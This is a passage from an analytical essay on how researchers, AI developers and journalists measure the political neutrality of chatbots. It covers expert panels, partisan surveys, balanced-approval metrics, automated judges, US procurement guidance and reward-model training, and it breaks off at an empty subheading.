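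These are good reasons to have someone outside the developers and the government do the work, but they don't show that experts judge neutrality well. Goldfarb and colleagues cite a 2009 article by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who concluded that expert intuition is reliable where there are regular patterns to learn and long practice with feedback. A doctor often finds out whether a diagnosis was right, but an editor who judges a report fair may get angry complaints from both sides. The Beirut experiment showed that such complaints are weak evidence of whether a report was fair. Goldfarb and colleagues also cite research, begun by Paul Meehl in 1954, in which simple rules often did better than the unaided judgement of clinicians. This research is better evidence for using a codebook than for having experts apply it.

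Forum AI also has a commercial interest in the results. According to Axios' *Campbell Brown co-launches Forum AI*, the company charges a monthly fee to evaluate AI systems and supplies data that AI companies can use to train their models. It pays some of its experts, and others own equity. Its investors include the venture fund of Perplexity, an AI search company that competes with the four chatbots in NewsBench but was not rated there. HumanX's conference profile of the co-founder, *Campbell Brown*, lists government contractors among the clients Forum AI helps to meet new requirements on bias and neutrality. The White House budget office had told federal agencies in December 2025 to buy only AI systems that meet a standard of ideological neutrality.

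Forum AI has conflicting incentives. Because it sells evaluations and training data, it gains when chatbots appear to have a serious problem, but it may also hesitate to embarrass a customer. A developer that buys data made with the same experts could improve its NewsBench score by learning their preferences, whether or not its answers became fairer. None of this shows that Forum AI altered a result, and it did publish an agreement figure below its own threshold. However, these business ties make it only partly independent of AI developers.

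The company answers that its experts have public reputations to protect and that it uses no anonymous raters. Its better-known experts include Larry Summers, a Democratic former treasury secretary, and Kevin McCarthy, a Republican former speaker of the House. But the October paper describes its two neutrality raters only as domain experts, and they come from a pool largely separate from the better-known experts. Readers therefore can't check whether the two had opposing sympathies, which would have made their agreement better evidence. Forum AI's *We're Teaching AI to Think Like World-Class Experts*, an earlier account of the method, says that the hardest cases go to a bipartisan panel and to the company's leadership team. The leadership team is a poor choice to settle these cases because it is responsible for the company's revenue.

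Forum AI keeps its test prompts secret so that developers can't train their models to pass them. That danger is real, but secrecy prevents outsiders from checking whether the prompts favour one side or whether the flagged answers deserved to be flagged. The company plans to keep about 65 per cent of the prompts each round and replace the rest. It could publish the prompts it retires, along with the answers, both experts' original ratings and the judge's verdicts, without revealing the prompts still in use. Outside researchers could then recruit experts of known and differing politics to rate the same answers with the same codebook, and see how many labels change.

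## Asking people on both sides of an issue

Forum AI did not publish the politics of its two neutrality raters, but two large American surveys had people on both sides rate AI answers and compared their ratings. In the first, Democrats and Republicans mostly agreed that AI answers leaned towards the Democrats. The second survey defined an impartial answer as one that both sides approve of as highly and as equally as possible. The raters in both surveys were members of the public, who could say how an answer struck them but had little chance to check whether it was true.

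### Comparing answers in pairs

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall ran the first survey in 2025, before Hall co-wrote Forum AI's paper. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and showed the answers to 10,007 Americans without naming the models. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 assessments, about 18 per person. The researchers counted an answer as neutral if people didn't see it as slanted towards either party.

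Respondents compared two answers at a time. They said which was more biased, or that both or neither were biased, and then which way the bias went, as Grimmer explains in Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*. Comparing pairs is easier because someone who can't say how much slant is too much can often still say which of two answers has more.

The researchers averaged these judgements into a slant score for each model. A negative score means a slant towards the Democrats. OpenAI's o3 scored −0.17, and respondents saw it as leaning Democratic on 27 topics and as unslanted on three. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −0.02, and respondents saw it as leaning Democratic on six topics, leaning Republican on three and unslanted on 21.

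Averages like these can hide disagreement. If each judgement counts as −1 for a Democratic slant, 0 for no slant and +1 for a Republican slant, a score of −0.17 could mean that 17 per cent of judgements were −1 and the rest were 0, or that 50 per cent were −1, 33 per cent were +1 and the rest were 0. An average close to neutral can hide disagreement too. The two groups of partisan students who rated the Beirut broadcasts each saw a bias against their own side, but weighting the groups equally would give an average of 4.8, on a scale where 5 meant fair.

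Researchers therefore need to break the scores down by party, as Harrison (2025) does in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*. On 18 of the 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw this slant in the models of all eight companies and Democrats saw it in those of seven, though Republicans thought it was stronger. Among all respondents, the perceived slant of OpenAI's models was four times that of Google's models, which were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

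In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall describes a later run that used models released by late summer 2025. Democrats saw a left-leaning slant in three of the five major models. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, scored furthest left, but in NewsBench's 2026 results most of Grok's failures leaned right. Newer versions of Grok and the different method could both explain the reversal.

One question was whether the United States should abolish the death penalty. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba answered that it should, because execution gives nobody a second chance, and did not mention victims' families or deterrence. Respondents rated this answer as left-leaning.

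The researchers' instructions may have encouraged one-sided answers. Schaul reports in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026) that the models had to write at the level of a 14-year-old's schoolwork, avoid the first person and leave "the essay" untitled. Essays usually argue for something, and simple language leaves less room for qualifications. The scores may therefore overstate how one-sided the same models were in ordinary use.

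### Whether the hostile media effect explains the result

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall argue that their results do not simply reflect the hostile media effect, in which people see neutral information as biased against their side. Democrats, Republicans and independents all saw a slant in the same direction. The questions were also about values, so respondents were unlikely to be mistaking facts for bias.

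Their point about direction is convincing against the strong form of the effect. If Democrats had reacted as the partisan students did to the Beirut broadcasts, they would have reported a slant towards the Republicans. A Democrat who says that an answer favours Democrats is also credible, because the usual partisan suspicion would lead that person to see a slant towards Republicans.

But psychologists also describe a weaker form of the effect. *(Mis)perception of bias in print media* (Litovsky, 2021) defines it as partisans' tendency to see content as *relatively* biased against their positions. The survey results fit that form, because Republicans saw more left-leaning slant than Democrats did. Suppose Republicans gave a model an average score of −0.25 and Democrats gave it −0.05. If partisanship moved each side's ratings by 0.10 in opposite directions, the underlying slant was −0.15. If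 it moved only the Republicans' ratings, the slant was −0.05. Both sides agree on the direction of the slant, but the first estimate of its size is three times the second.

The point about values is weaker. Some of the topics, such as tariffs and whether Russia is an ally, depend a good deal on facts. Another question was whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territories for resources. Someone can notice that a firm "no" to this sounds more like one party than the other without thinking the answer is unfair. Democrats' ratings therefore show that they recognised the politics of the answers, but not necessarily that they wanted different answers.

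### Telling the models to be neutral

Westwood and colleagues also told the models to take a neutral stance. Respondents then saw less slant in the answers and, Harrison reports, thought they were of higher quality. Perceived slant changed most among Republicans, according to the Polarization Research Lab. A Google model's answer on the death penalty now included strong arguments from both sides and a statement that Americans had reached no consensus.

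The neutral answers used more words such as "balance", "complex" and "careful". It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from this tone and how much from the added arguments. A model could put "this is a complex issue" in front of the same one-sided case. Researchers could separate the two effects by adding only the cautious wording to some answers and only the missing arguments to others, then comparing how slanted people rate each version.

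### Maximum equal approval

In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) assess neutrality by measuring approval from both sides. Drawing on research into mediation, they argue that the purpose of neutrality is to keep both sides' trust. Their standard is more demanding than a survey about slant, which would count a refusal to answer as neutral if nobody thought it favoured a party.

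For a question x and an answer y, let s₁(x, y) be the average approval of the answer among people on one side, and s₂(x, y) the average on the other. Both run from 0 to 1. An answer belongs to the Pareto frontier, P(x), if no other answer would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. The answer with maximum equal approval, y*, is the one on the frontier with the smallest imbalance:

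y* = the y in P(x) that minimises |s₁(x, y) − s₂(x, y)|

Suppose researchers test three answers to the question of whether the congestion charge has worked.

| Answer | Supporters' approval | Opponents' approval | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: lists only the benefits | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| B: gives the best case for each side | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| C: says only that opinions differ | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 |

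Answer C isn't on the frontier because both sides prefer B, even though C has no gap. A and B are on the frontier because switching from either one to the other lowers one side's approval. B has the smaller gap of the two, so it is the neutral answer.

The rule can be unstable when researchers test only a few answers. If opponents' approval of B were 0.54 instead of 0.65, B would no longer beat C with both groups. C would join the frontier and win with a gap of zero, even though B's approval would be 15 points higher among supporters and only one point lower among opponents. Stray and colleagues also consider choosing the answer with the highest minimum approval, but that answer would be C too.

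This problem arises because researchers can only use the answers they have tested. In theory, small changes of wording should produce answers with nearly every possible combination of scores, and a frontier without gaps crosses the line of equal approval at one point.

### Default, one-sided and balanced answers

Stray and colleagues chose 20 disputed American policy issues and collected ten questions on each, nearly all adapted from Reddit posts. Some questions were calmly worded, and others were heavily loaded for or against the policy. Each question got eight answers, for 1,600 in all. Five of the eight were default answers from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick, written with no political instructions.

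GPT-5.4 wrote the other three answers. One argued for the policy and another against it, both stating their arguments as facts. To make the third, balanced answer, the model shortened these two into paragraphs of equal length and added a brief opening and a closing that took no side. The researchers varied which side came first and kept the answers to about 150 words.

The 7,434 participants gave their position on four of the issues and read one answer on each. They rated each answer on seven statements, which produced the 208,152 evaluations in the published dataset, PARETO. The main results use "I approve of this AI response", scored from 0 for "strongly disagree" to 1 for "strongly agree". To combine results across issues, the researchers labelled one side of each issue as more conservative and the other as more liberal.

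| Answer | Approval, conservative side | Approval, liberal side | Issues where it was on the frontier | Issues where it had maximum equal approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 65% | 10% |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 35% | 15% |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 75% | 15% |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 5% | 0% |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 50% | 0% |
| GPT, conservative side only | 0.74 | 0.48 | 85% | 0% |
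| GPT, liberal side only | 0.47 | 0.75 | 70% | 0% |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 85% | 60% |

The balanced answers scored eight points higher than GPT's default answers among conservatives and three points lower among liberals. Grok's default answers were as even as the balanced ones on average, but both sides liked them less. They were even partly because opposite leans cancelled out, as they pleased liberals more on abortion and conservatives more on deportation.

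Both sides approved of the balanced answers only mildly, rating them a little below "agree" on a scale where "agree" scores 0.75 and "neither agree nor disagree" scores 0.50. Still, participants strongly disliked only 4 per cent of the balanced answers they read, whereas a strong hostile media effect should have made each side reject them as biased. Among the people who strongly disliked a balanced answer, 45 per cent complained that it was one-sided, although it gave both sides equal space, so the effect seems to have persisted in a small minority. The participants were also probably less involved in the issues than the students in the Beirut study.

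### Issues that don't follow left and right

On every issue, at least one kind of answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. The best answers reached 0.70 with both on school vouchers and on whether the First Amendment should protect hate speech. High approval from both sides was harder to get on abortion and healthcare. Conservatives' approval was 26 per cent lower for a balanced answer on abortion than for one on their own side. For liberals, the equivalent drop on cutting police funding was 14 per cent.

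Because the two paragraphs were the same length, Stray and colleagues attribute these large losses to people disapproving of any mention of the other side. But arguments of equal length can differ in strength. GPT may have done a poor job of shortening the case against abortion, which would have given conservatives a reason to mark the answer down.

Liberals generally approved of the models' default answers more than conservatives did, but on school vouchers and hate speech, conservatives approved more of most of the defaults. Both sides also approved less of answers to politically charged questions, so a test made only of calmly worded questions would overstate how much people approve of the models' answers.

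Each participant answered four of the 20 questions, and most took the liberal side on some issues and the conservative side on others. A statistical analysis of their positions found a main left-right division, but views on labour unions and the death penalty were only loosely related to it. The exact strength of these relationships is uncertain because each person answered so few questions.

Grouping raters by party can hide bias on issues that divide both parties. Suppose half of each party supports unions. An answer that pleased every union supporter and annoyed every opponent would get the same average approval from Democrats and Republicans, so it would look neutral. Grouping raters by their position on unions would show the difference in approval.

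### When disagreement is the result

Researchers who use Krippendorff's alpha usually try to reduce disagreement between raters. Stray and colleagues instead keep the disagreement between the two sides and report it. If they had averaged everyone together, with equal numbers on each side, the one-sided conservative and one-sided liberal answers would both have scored 0.61, and Grok's defaults about the same, even though the three kinds of answer are very different.

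Both sides are needed because people rated one-sided answers in their favour about as fair as balanced ones. On average, agreement that "This AI response is fair" was at most 2 per cent lower for balanced answers than for answers that took the rater's own side. A panel drawn from one side could therefore sincerely pass one-sided answers, with high agreement among its members.

This may also explain an apparent conflict between the surveys. Hall reports in *AI's Political Architecture* that Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave higher quality ratings to answers scored as unslanted. In PARETO, each side slightly preferred answers that argued for its own position. But Stray and colleagues decided in advance which answers took a side, while Hall's respondents judged slant for themselves, and people may not notice a slant they agree with.

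Disagreement within a side still matters, but Stray and colleagues report no agreement coefficient for either side. An average approval of 0.70 could mean that nearly everyone chose "agree", or that 70 per cent strongly agreed and 30 per cent strongly disagreed. In the second case, the side may combine two groups with different views. Since the data are public, others could calculate alpha for each side. High agreement within the sides and a large gap between them would suggest a real difference of values, while low agreement within both might mean that the sides were badly defined or the ratings careless.

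Each answer had only about 19 raters, or nine on each side if the issue divided people evenly. That is too few to judge a single answer, so the results by issue combine ten answers of the same kind, which still gives only about 93 people on each side. If individual ratings typically differ from the average by 0.3, the gap between the sides has a margin of error of about 0.09. The balanced answers' overall advantage looks reliable, but on some issues another kind of answer might well have come out ahead with a different sample.

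### False balance and the choice of sides

Approval measures can reward false balance, which is presenting a weak position as equal to a strong one. When Schaul tested newer models in 2026, Gemini gave arguments for and against conquering new territories for resources, while no other model argued for conquest. A reader who approves of hearing both sides might approve of Gemini's answer too. One PARETO participant objected to a balanced answer on school vouchers because they thought there was only one side.

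Complaints about false balance were rare. If the balanced answers received an equal share of the ratings, about 3,700 people rated one, about 150 strongly disliked it, and about 15 of those objected to false balance. But the low number of complaints is weak evidence, because people misled by false balance won't complain about it.

Stray and colleagues reply that they chose questions about values, such as whether to tax carbon, rather than questions of fact, such as whether the climate is changing. They also expect each side to punish misleading arguments from the other, which would push answers towards accuracy. That works only if the other side recognises that an argument is misleading. For example, many opponents of the congestion charge might wrongly believe that it has slowed ambulances. An answer that repeated the claim would please them, and supporters who had never looked into it might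 let it pass. The researchers accept that this is an open empirical question. A study could test it by planting a false claim in half of the copies of an answer and checking whether the other side's approval falls.

They also argue that a view held by enough people to cause a recognisable controversy is no longer fringe, and that people whose views are shut out may abandon the shared source. This is a good reason for an answer to describe a popular mistaken belief, but not to present it as well supported.

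Someone also has to decide what the sides are. Survey participants had to choose between stricter gun control and broad Second Amendment rights, although a person could want some of each. On student debt, the researchers selected a question about cancelling $10,000, but the positions they list for participants mention no amount. Someone who would cancel $10,000 but not a whole loan might change sides depending on the wording, and both sides' approval scores would then change even if the AI's answers stayed the same.

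Stray and colleagues suggest choosing positions from the distribution of public opinion. With k positions and n people, any group of at least n/k people with sufficiently similar views would be guaranteed proportional representation. With four positions, a quarter of the population would be enough. Researchers wouldn't have to pick the sides by hand, but someone must still choose k and the population. For an answer about Gaza, a sample of Americans could produce different sides from a sample of Israelis and Palestinians.

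Critics might also object that treating two sides equally favours the side that already has more power. The researchers reply that maximum equal approval gives a small side the same weight as a large one, and that people often disagree about which side has more power. A drawback of equal weight is that a small group that dislikes every answer but one can largely decide which answer counts as neutral.

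### What experts could add

Members of the public may also miss factual errors. Stray and colleagues expected participants to finish the whole survey in about ten minutes, which left two and a half minutes to read each answer, rate it seven times and write a comment. The EBU's journalists, by contrast, sometimes needed hours. Nearly a quarter of the people who liked a default answer mentioned its accuracy, but few could have had time to check it.

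Experts could check the facts first, so that the public rated only answers without known errors. Specialists from each side could then say whether an answer made the best case for their position. If specialists who oppose abortion found GPT's paragraph weak, a better one might win some of the approval that conservatives withheld. If they found it strong, that would support the researchers' view that people were objecting to the other side being included.

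Hall warns in his essay against an "'expert'-driven monoculture around what counts as evidence or truth". That risk would be smaller if experts only corrected errors and supplied missing arguments, and people on both sides decided whether the finished answer was fair. The experts would still have to agree on which claims count as errors, which would be harder for an answer about a war than for one about a traffic count.

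## Automated bias tests by AI developers and outsiders, and whether they agree

A survey like PARETO takes thousands of people, and its results start to go out of date as soon as a developer releases a new model. In late 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic, the developers of ChatGPT and Claude, each published a cheaper test in which an automated judge rates the answers, and each reported good results for its own models. Outsiders ran their own tests in 2026, and their results conflicted. *The Washington Post* found OpenAI's model the most one-sided of the six it tested, while a team led by Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden found an OpenAI model the most balanced of six.

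### OpenAI's five kinds of bias

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 prompts on 100 topics, which the company took from American party platforms and cultural disputes. Each topic has five prompts: a neutral one, plus a mildly slanted one and an emotionally charged one from each side. On immigration, the neutral prompt asks about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The charged conservative prompt complains of an invasion and asks why the military isn't making the border safer.

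The judge, a version of GPT-5, looks for five faults. Suppose a user asks, "Why does the council keep robbing motorists with the congestion charge?" An answer that puts "robbing" in scare quotes dismisses the user's view, which OpenAI calls user invalidation. An answer that calls the council a gang of thieves amplifies the user's view, which is user escalation. An answer that says "I think the charge is unfair" is personal political expression, and one that gives only the critics' evidence is asymmetric coverage. The fifth fault is refusing to answer without a good reason.

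OpenAI's bias scores run from 0 to 1, with lower scores meaning less bias. The worst scores for two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, were 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower than their predecessors. OpenAI found little or no bias on neutral and mildly slanted prompts, and moderate bias on charged ones.

OpenAI also ran the judge on a sample of real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT answers showed signs of political bias. That is a percentage of all answers, including those that have nothing to do with politics. If one answer in 1,000 concerned a political dispute, up to 10 per cent of those answers could be biased and OpenAI's estimate could still be correct.

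To check the judge, OpenAI's researchers wrote reference answers that illustrated the company's standard of objectivity. The same answers had guided the codebook, so the check mainly shows that the judge applies the standard as OpenAI intended. The company does not report how often human raters agreed with the judge or with one another. Even the reference answers did not get a perfect score of zero, so their scores are a fairer benchmark for models. GPT-5 also gave its own answers the best scores, and a judge from another company would have made the improvement more convincing.

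OpenAI's charged liberal prompts produced more bias than its charged conservative ones, but this may be partly because of how OpenAI wrote them. Its published liberal and conservative examples are not equivalent. On immigration, the mildly liberal prompt asks why conservatives oppose immigrants at the southern border, while the mildly conservative one asks for the biggest costs of an open border. The first is about people's motives and the second is about a policy's effects, so a fair model might answer them differently.

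### Anthropic's paired prompts

Anthropic tests for political bias by giving a model the same task from opposing sides. Its *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, covering nine kinds of task, such as persuasive essays, stories and jokes. For example, one prompt in a pair might be to write an essay in favour of keeping the congestion charge, and the other to write one in favour of scrapping it.

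The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, rates the answers on three measures. The first is even-handedness, which means that both answers in a pair show similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. The second is whether an answer acknowledges opposing perspectives, and the third is whether the model refuses the task.

On Anthropic's measure of even-handedness, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent, xAI's Grok 4 96, Claude Opus 4.1 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94, GPT-5 89 and Meta's Llama 4 66. But Gemini was also one of the two models least likely to acknowledge the other side, which is possible because a model that writes equally fervent, one-sided essays for both sides is even-handed by Anthropic's definition.

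The models were not tested under quite the same conditions. Claude ran with instructions to be balanced on politics in its system prompt, the standing text that precedes every conversation, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without a system prompt. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can make an appreciable difference, so GPT-5's lower score may be partly due to the lack of one.

Anthropic's *Election safeguards update* gives newer scores of 95 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Scores this high leave little room to measure improvement, though the test can still detect when a new model is worse.

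### When two automated judges disagree

Anthropic had other models rate a subsample of the answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on even-handedness 92 per cent of the time and with Claude Opus 4.1 94 per cent of the time. In a similar evaluation, human raters agreed with each other only 85 per cent of the time, and Anthropic concludes that the models were substantially more consistent than people. It does not report how often the models agreed with the people, which would show whether an automated judge can replace human raters.

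These agreement figures are also raw percentages, and most pairs passed. The six models' even-handedness scores average 89.5 per cent. If both AI judges passed that share of pairs, 92 per cent agreement would give an alpha of only about 0.57. For the human raters, 85 per cent agreement would give an alpha of 0.20 with the same share of passes, but 0.70 if half the pairs had passed. The raw percentages therefore don't establish that the AI judges were more consistent than the human raters.

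The appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* compares Claude and GPT-5 as judges on 250 prompts. The even-handedness scores they gave differed most for Llama 4, so Anthropic's staff read some of the answers. GPT-5 had sometimes passed pairs of answers in which one sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user asked. For example, a model might write three paragraphs in favour of keeping a congestion charge, but reply to the opposite request by saying only that the issue is complex and people disagree. GPT-5 also passed pairs in which both sides got real help but one case was noticeably better argued, whereas Claude failed such pairs.

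Claude's verdicts seem closer to the codebook, which calls for similar depth and evidence. But some of the disagreement may come from differences in strictness rather than interpretation. Anthropic based Claude's ratings on the probabilities Claude gave to possible verdicts and GPT-5's ratings on its written verdicts, so Anthropic could not set exactly the same threshold for both.

The judges may have agreed much less often on Llama, the model with the most faults, than their average agreement rate of 92 per cent suggests. If they had agreed on 95 per cent of pairs from each of the other five models, they would have agreed on only 77 per cent of Llama's.

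Anthropic also found a correlation of 0.86 between the overall even-handedness scores that the two judges gave each model. It takes this as evidence that the results don't depend strongly on the choice of judge. However, Llama's low score accounts for nearly four-fifths of the variation among the six published scores, so a high correlation is weak evidence that the two judges would rank the other five models in the same order.

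### Thirty-word answers and Swedish essays

*The Washington Post* published its test in June 2026. It limited answers to 30 words and recorded whether each contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both, according to a summary of Schaul's article. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 per cent of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93 per cent of cases. Even Grok and Arya, a chatbot from Gab positioned as conservative, leaned left more often than not.

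A 30-word limit leaves little room for qualifications but enough for two sides. "Supporters say it has cut central traffic and cleaned the air; opponents say it pushed cars onto the ring road and costs low-paid drivers most" takes 25. Gemini's results confirm that the limit did not force models to be one-sided. However, the limit may have exaggerated the slant of a model that usually presents one side first and the other later.

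For *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues had six models write about 107 policy proposals before Sweden's parliamentary election in September. Most of the proposals came from online guides that match voters with parties. The researchers combined each proposal with 77 writing tasks, such as speeches and opinion pieces, and worded every prompt in neutral, favourable and unfavourable forms. This produced 148,302 prompts across the six models.

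The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated each text on a five-point scale from "only pro" to "only con", with refusals in a separate category. The middle rating covered texts that were roughly balanced, descriptive or unclear. The researchers had prepared 540 texts for two human raters, but the raters had not finished when the paper appeared, so nobody knows yet how closely the judge's ratings match people's.

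On neutral prompts, OpenAI's model wrote mostly balanced texts on 77 of the 107 proposals, Gemini on 43, Claude on 31 and Grok on 9. All six models' average positions were closest to those of the Social Democrats, the largest of Sweden's eight parliamentary parties, but the differences between parties were not statistically significant. Chalmers University of Technology's press release, *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), identified Grok as the exception.

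The method for comparing models with parties makes the "middle ground" hard to interpret. Models could score anywhere from −2 (completely against a proposal) to +2 (completely for it), but parties could score only −2, −1, +1 or +2. A model that wrote a balanced text every time would score 0 on every proposal. It would be 1 point away from a party that scored −1 or +1 on a proposal, and 2 points away from one that scored −2 or +2. It would therefore be closest overall to the party with the fewest scores of −2 or +2, whether that party was on the left or the right.

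The "neutral" prompts may also have invited support. The paper's example is a prompt for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which is close to a request for the case in favour. No model wrote mostly against any of the 107 proposals. The five models other than Grok averaged +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act, although these proposals are politically opposed. Bruinsma and colleagues warn that supporting a proposal as worded is not the same as having a political leaning. But a model that writes in support of proposals from both left and right can look centrist in a comparison with the parties.

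This tendency can't explain Grok's results. It scored −0.46 on the third legal gender and +1.92 on repealing the Act, both conservative positions. It was also more favourable than the other models to deporting dual citizens and imprisoning children. The evidence that Grok is to the right of the other models is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the others are in the middle.

### Why OpenAI's models got opposite verdicts

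Two judges can agree because they are following the same codebook and rating the same answers. Agreement about a model between separate tests, with different prompts and judges, is better evidence that the tests measured something real. But the tests have to be designed to measure the same thing, and these four were not.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | *Washington Post* | Chalmers team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
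| Unbiased means | Free of five faults | Equally good help for opposing requests | Arguments from left and right | Neither for nor against the proposal |
| Prompts | About 500, some emotionally charged | 1,350 opposing pairs | Political questions, answers of up to 30 words | 107 proposals × 77 writing tasks × 3 wordings |
| Versions | GPT-4o, o3, GPT-5 | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4, Llama 4 | GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, among others | GPT Chat Latest (May 2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Mistral Large |
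| Language | English | English | English | Swedish |
| Judge | GPT-5 thinking | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | The newspaper's left-right classification | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Verdict on OpenAI's model | Near-objective except on charged prompts | 89% even-handed, fifth of six | Most one-sided of six | Most often balanced of six |

The different definitions could explain much of the conflict over OpenAI's models. Suppose a model writes that the congestion charge has cleaned the air but hurts low-paid drivers. The Chalmers team's judge would probably call this balanced, since the answer gives one point for the charge and one against. The *Post* might class both points as left-leaning, because one is about the environment and the other about inequality.

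Length is another likely cause, since the Chalmers team allowed several hundred words. The choice of country may matter too. Bruinsma and colleagues report that all the models in a similar American study leaned towards the Democrats, and suggest that the difference is partly because Swedish politics is further left. Models from the same developer can also differ. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?* notes that GPT-5.6 scored furthest left on a political questionnaire, while GPT-4o was among the most moderate.

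Because the *Post* and the Chalmers team differed in all these ways at once, their results can't show which difference mattered most. A researcher could put the *Post*'s questions to a single version of ChatGPT, with and without the word limit and in both languages, and classify every answer both ways. If the slant mostly disappeared without the word limit, the limit would be the main explanation.

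Other apparent conflicts are easier to resolve. Anthropic's 96 per cent score for Claude Sonnet 4.6 measures whether the model helps both sides equally when they ask. A model could do that perfectly and still lean left when a user asks an open question, so this is compatible with Forum AI's finding that most of Claude's neutrality failures leaned left. Similarly, Grok could lean left by the *Post*'s standard and still be to the right of the other models in the Chalmers study.

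### Where the tests do agree

One part of the Chalmers study closely resembles Anthropic's test. The researchers asked each model to argue that a proposal was a good idea (the favourable prompt) or a bad one (the unfavourable prompt), and counted how often the text took the requested side. The average of the two rates can be compared with Anthropic's figure.

| Developer | Even-handedness in Anthropic's test | Took the requested side in the Chalmers study |
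|---|---|---|
| Google | 97% | 96% |
| xAI | 96% | 95% |
| Anthropic | 94–95% | 95% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 91% |

The top three are too close to rank, and only Gemini was the same version in both tests. But OpenAI's model came last of the four each time, with different judges and in different languages, so a quirk of one judge probably doesn't explain the result. In the Chalmers study, OpenAI's model took the requested side in 98 per cent of texts when asked to argue against a proposal, but only 83 per cent when asked to argue for one. If it was adding balance that nobody had asked for, the same tendency that made it look impartial on neutral prompts lowered its score here.

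This agreement is evidence that the tests measure how well a model argues either side on request, but it isn't evidence about ordinary questions, where the tests' results conflict.

Gemini has the most consistent record on impartiality. Members of the public saw almost no overall slant in Gemini 2.5 Pro in the 2025 survey, the same version scored highest for even-handedness in Anthropic's test, and its successor gave both sides in nearly all its answers to the *Post*. The three tests used different definitions of impartiality and different raters. But Forum AI found that Gemini's neutrality failures leaned left five times as often as right, so a model can do well on average and still make most of its mistakes in one direction.

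### Neutrality rules for US government purchases

The US government now asks sellers of AI models for evidence of neutrality, but it has not chosen a test. An executive order of July 2025 set two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The second bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them. The budget office's guidance of December 2025, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), told agencies to request at least an acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model, user guides and a way to report biased answers. Agencies may also ask for the results of bias tests, and the guidance gives pairs of political prompts as an example. It sets no pass mark, so a developer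 could submit whichever test makes its model look least biased, and no test of answers can establish what the developer intended. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) reports that a June 2026 draft from the General Services Administration, which manages many federal contracts, would have let the government run unannounced tests with benchmarks it need not disclose in advance. The agency issued AI contract terms on 1 October, effective 19 October, ahead of formal rulemaking, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). The Pentagon issued its own guidance on the two principles later that month, according to *Pentagon issues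 guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026).

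## What happens when impartiality ratings are used to train a model

A developer can also use impartiality ratings to train a model to give the answers that raters prefer. Forum AI already supplies data for this purpose. Errors in the ratings then affect the answers that users read, as well as the published scores. Collecting more ratings reduces the effect of random errors, but if raters share an error, training reproduces it and may exaggerate it.

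### From ratings to a reward model

Raters usually see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. The developer collects thousands of these choices and uses them to train a reward model, an AI model that gives any answer a score. The standard method relies on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

chance that a rater prefers A to B = exp(r_A) ÷ (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

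Here r_A and r_B are the two answers' scores. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible under the formula, which depends only on the difference between the scores. If 70 per cent of raters prefer a balanced answer about the congestion charge to a one-sided one, the balanced answer's score should be higher by ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3), or about 0.85.

The scores then steer the training of the model that answers users. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the result that this training approximates:

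new probability of an answer = old probability × exp(β × score) ÷ Z

The number β sets how strongly training favours high scores, and Z scales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Suppose the old model gave the balanced and one-sided answers equally often. With β at 1, the new model gives the balanced answer 70 per cent of the time, the same as the share of raters who preferred it. With β at 5, it gives the balanced answer 98.6 per cent of the time, so users would almost never see the answer that three in ten raters preferred.

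Training on the ratings makes the majority's preference the model's normal behaviour. This is good if the majority was right about which answer was impartial, but if it was wrong, training amplifies a modest mistake.

### Random errors and shared errors

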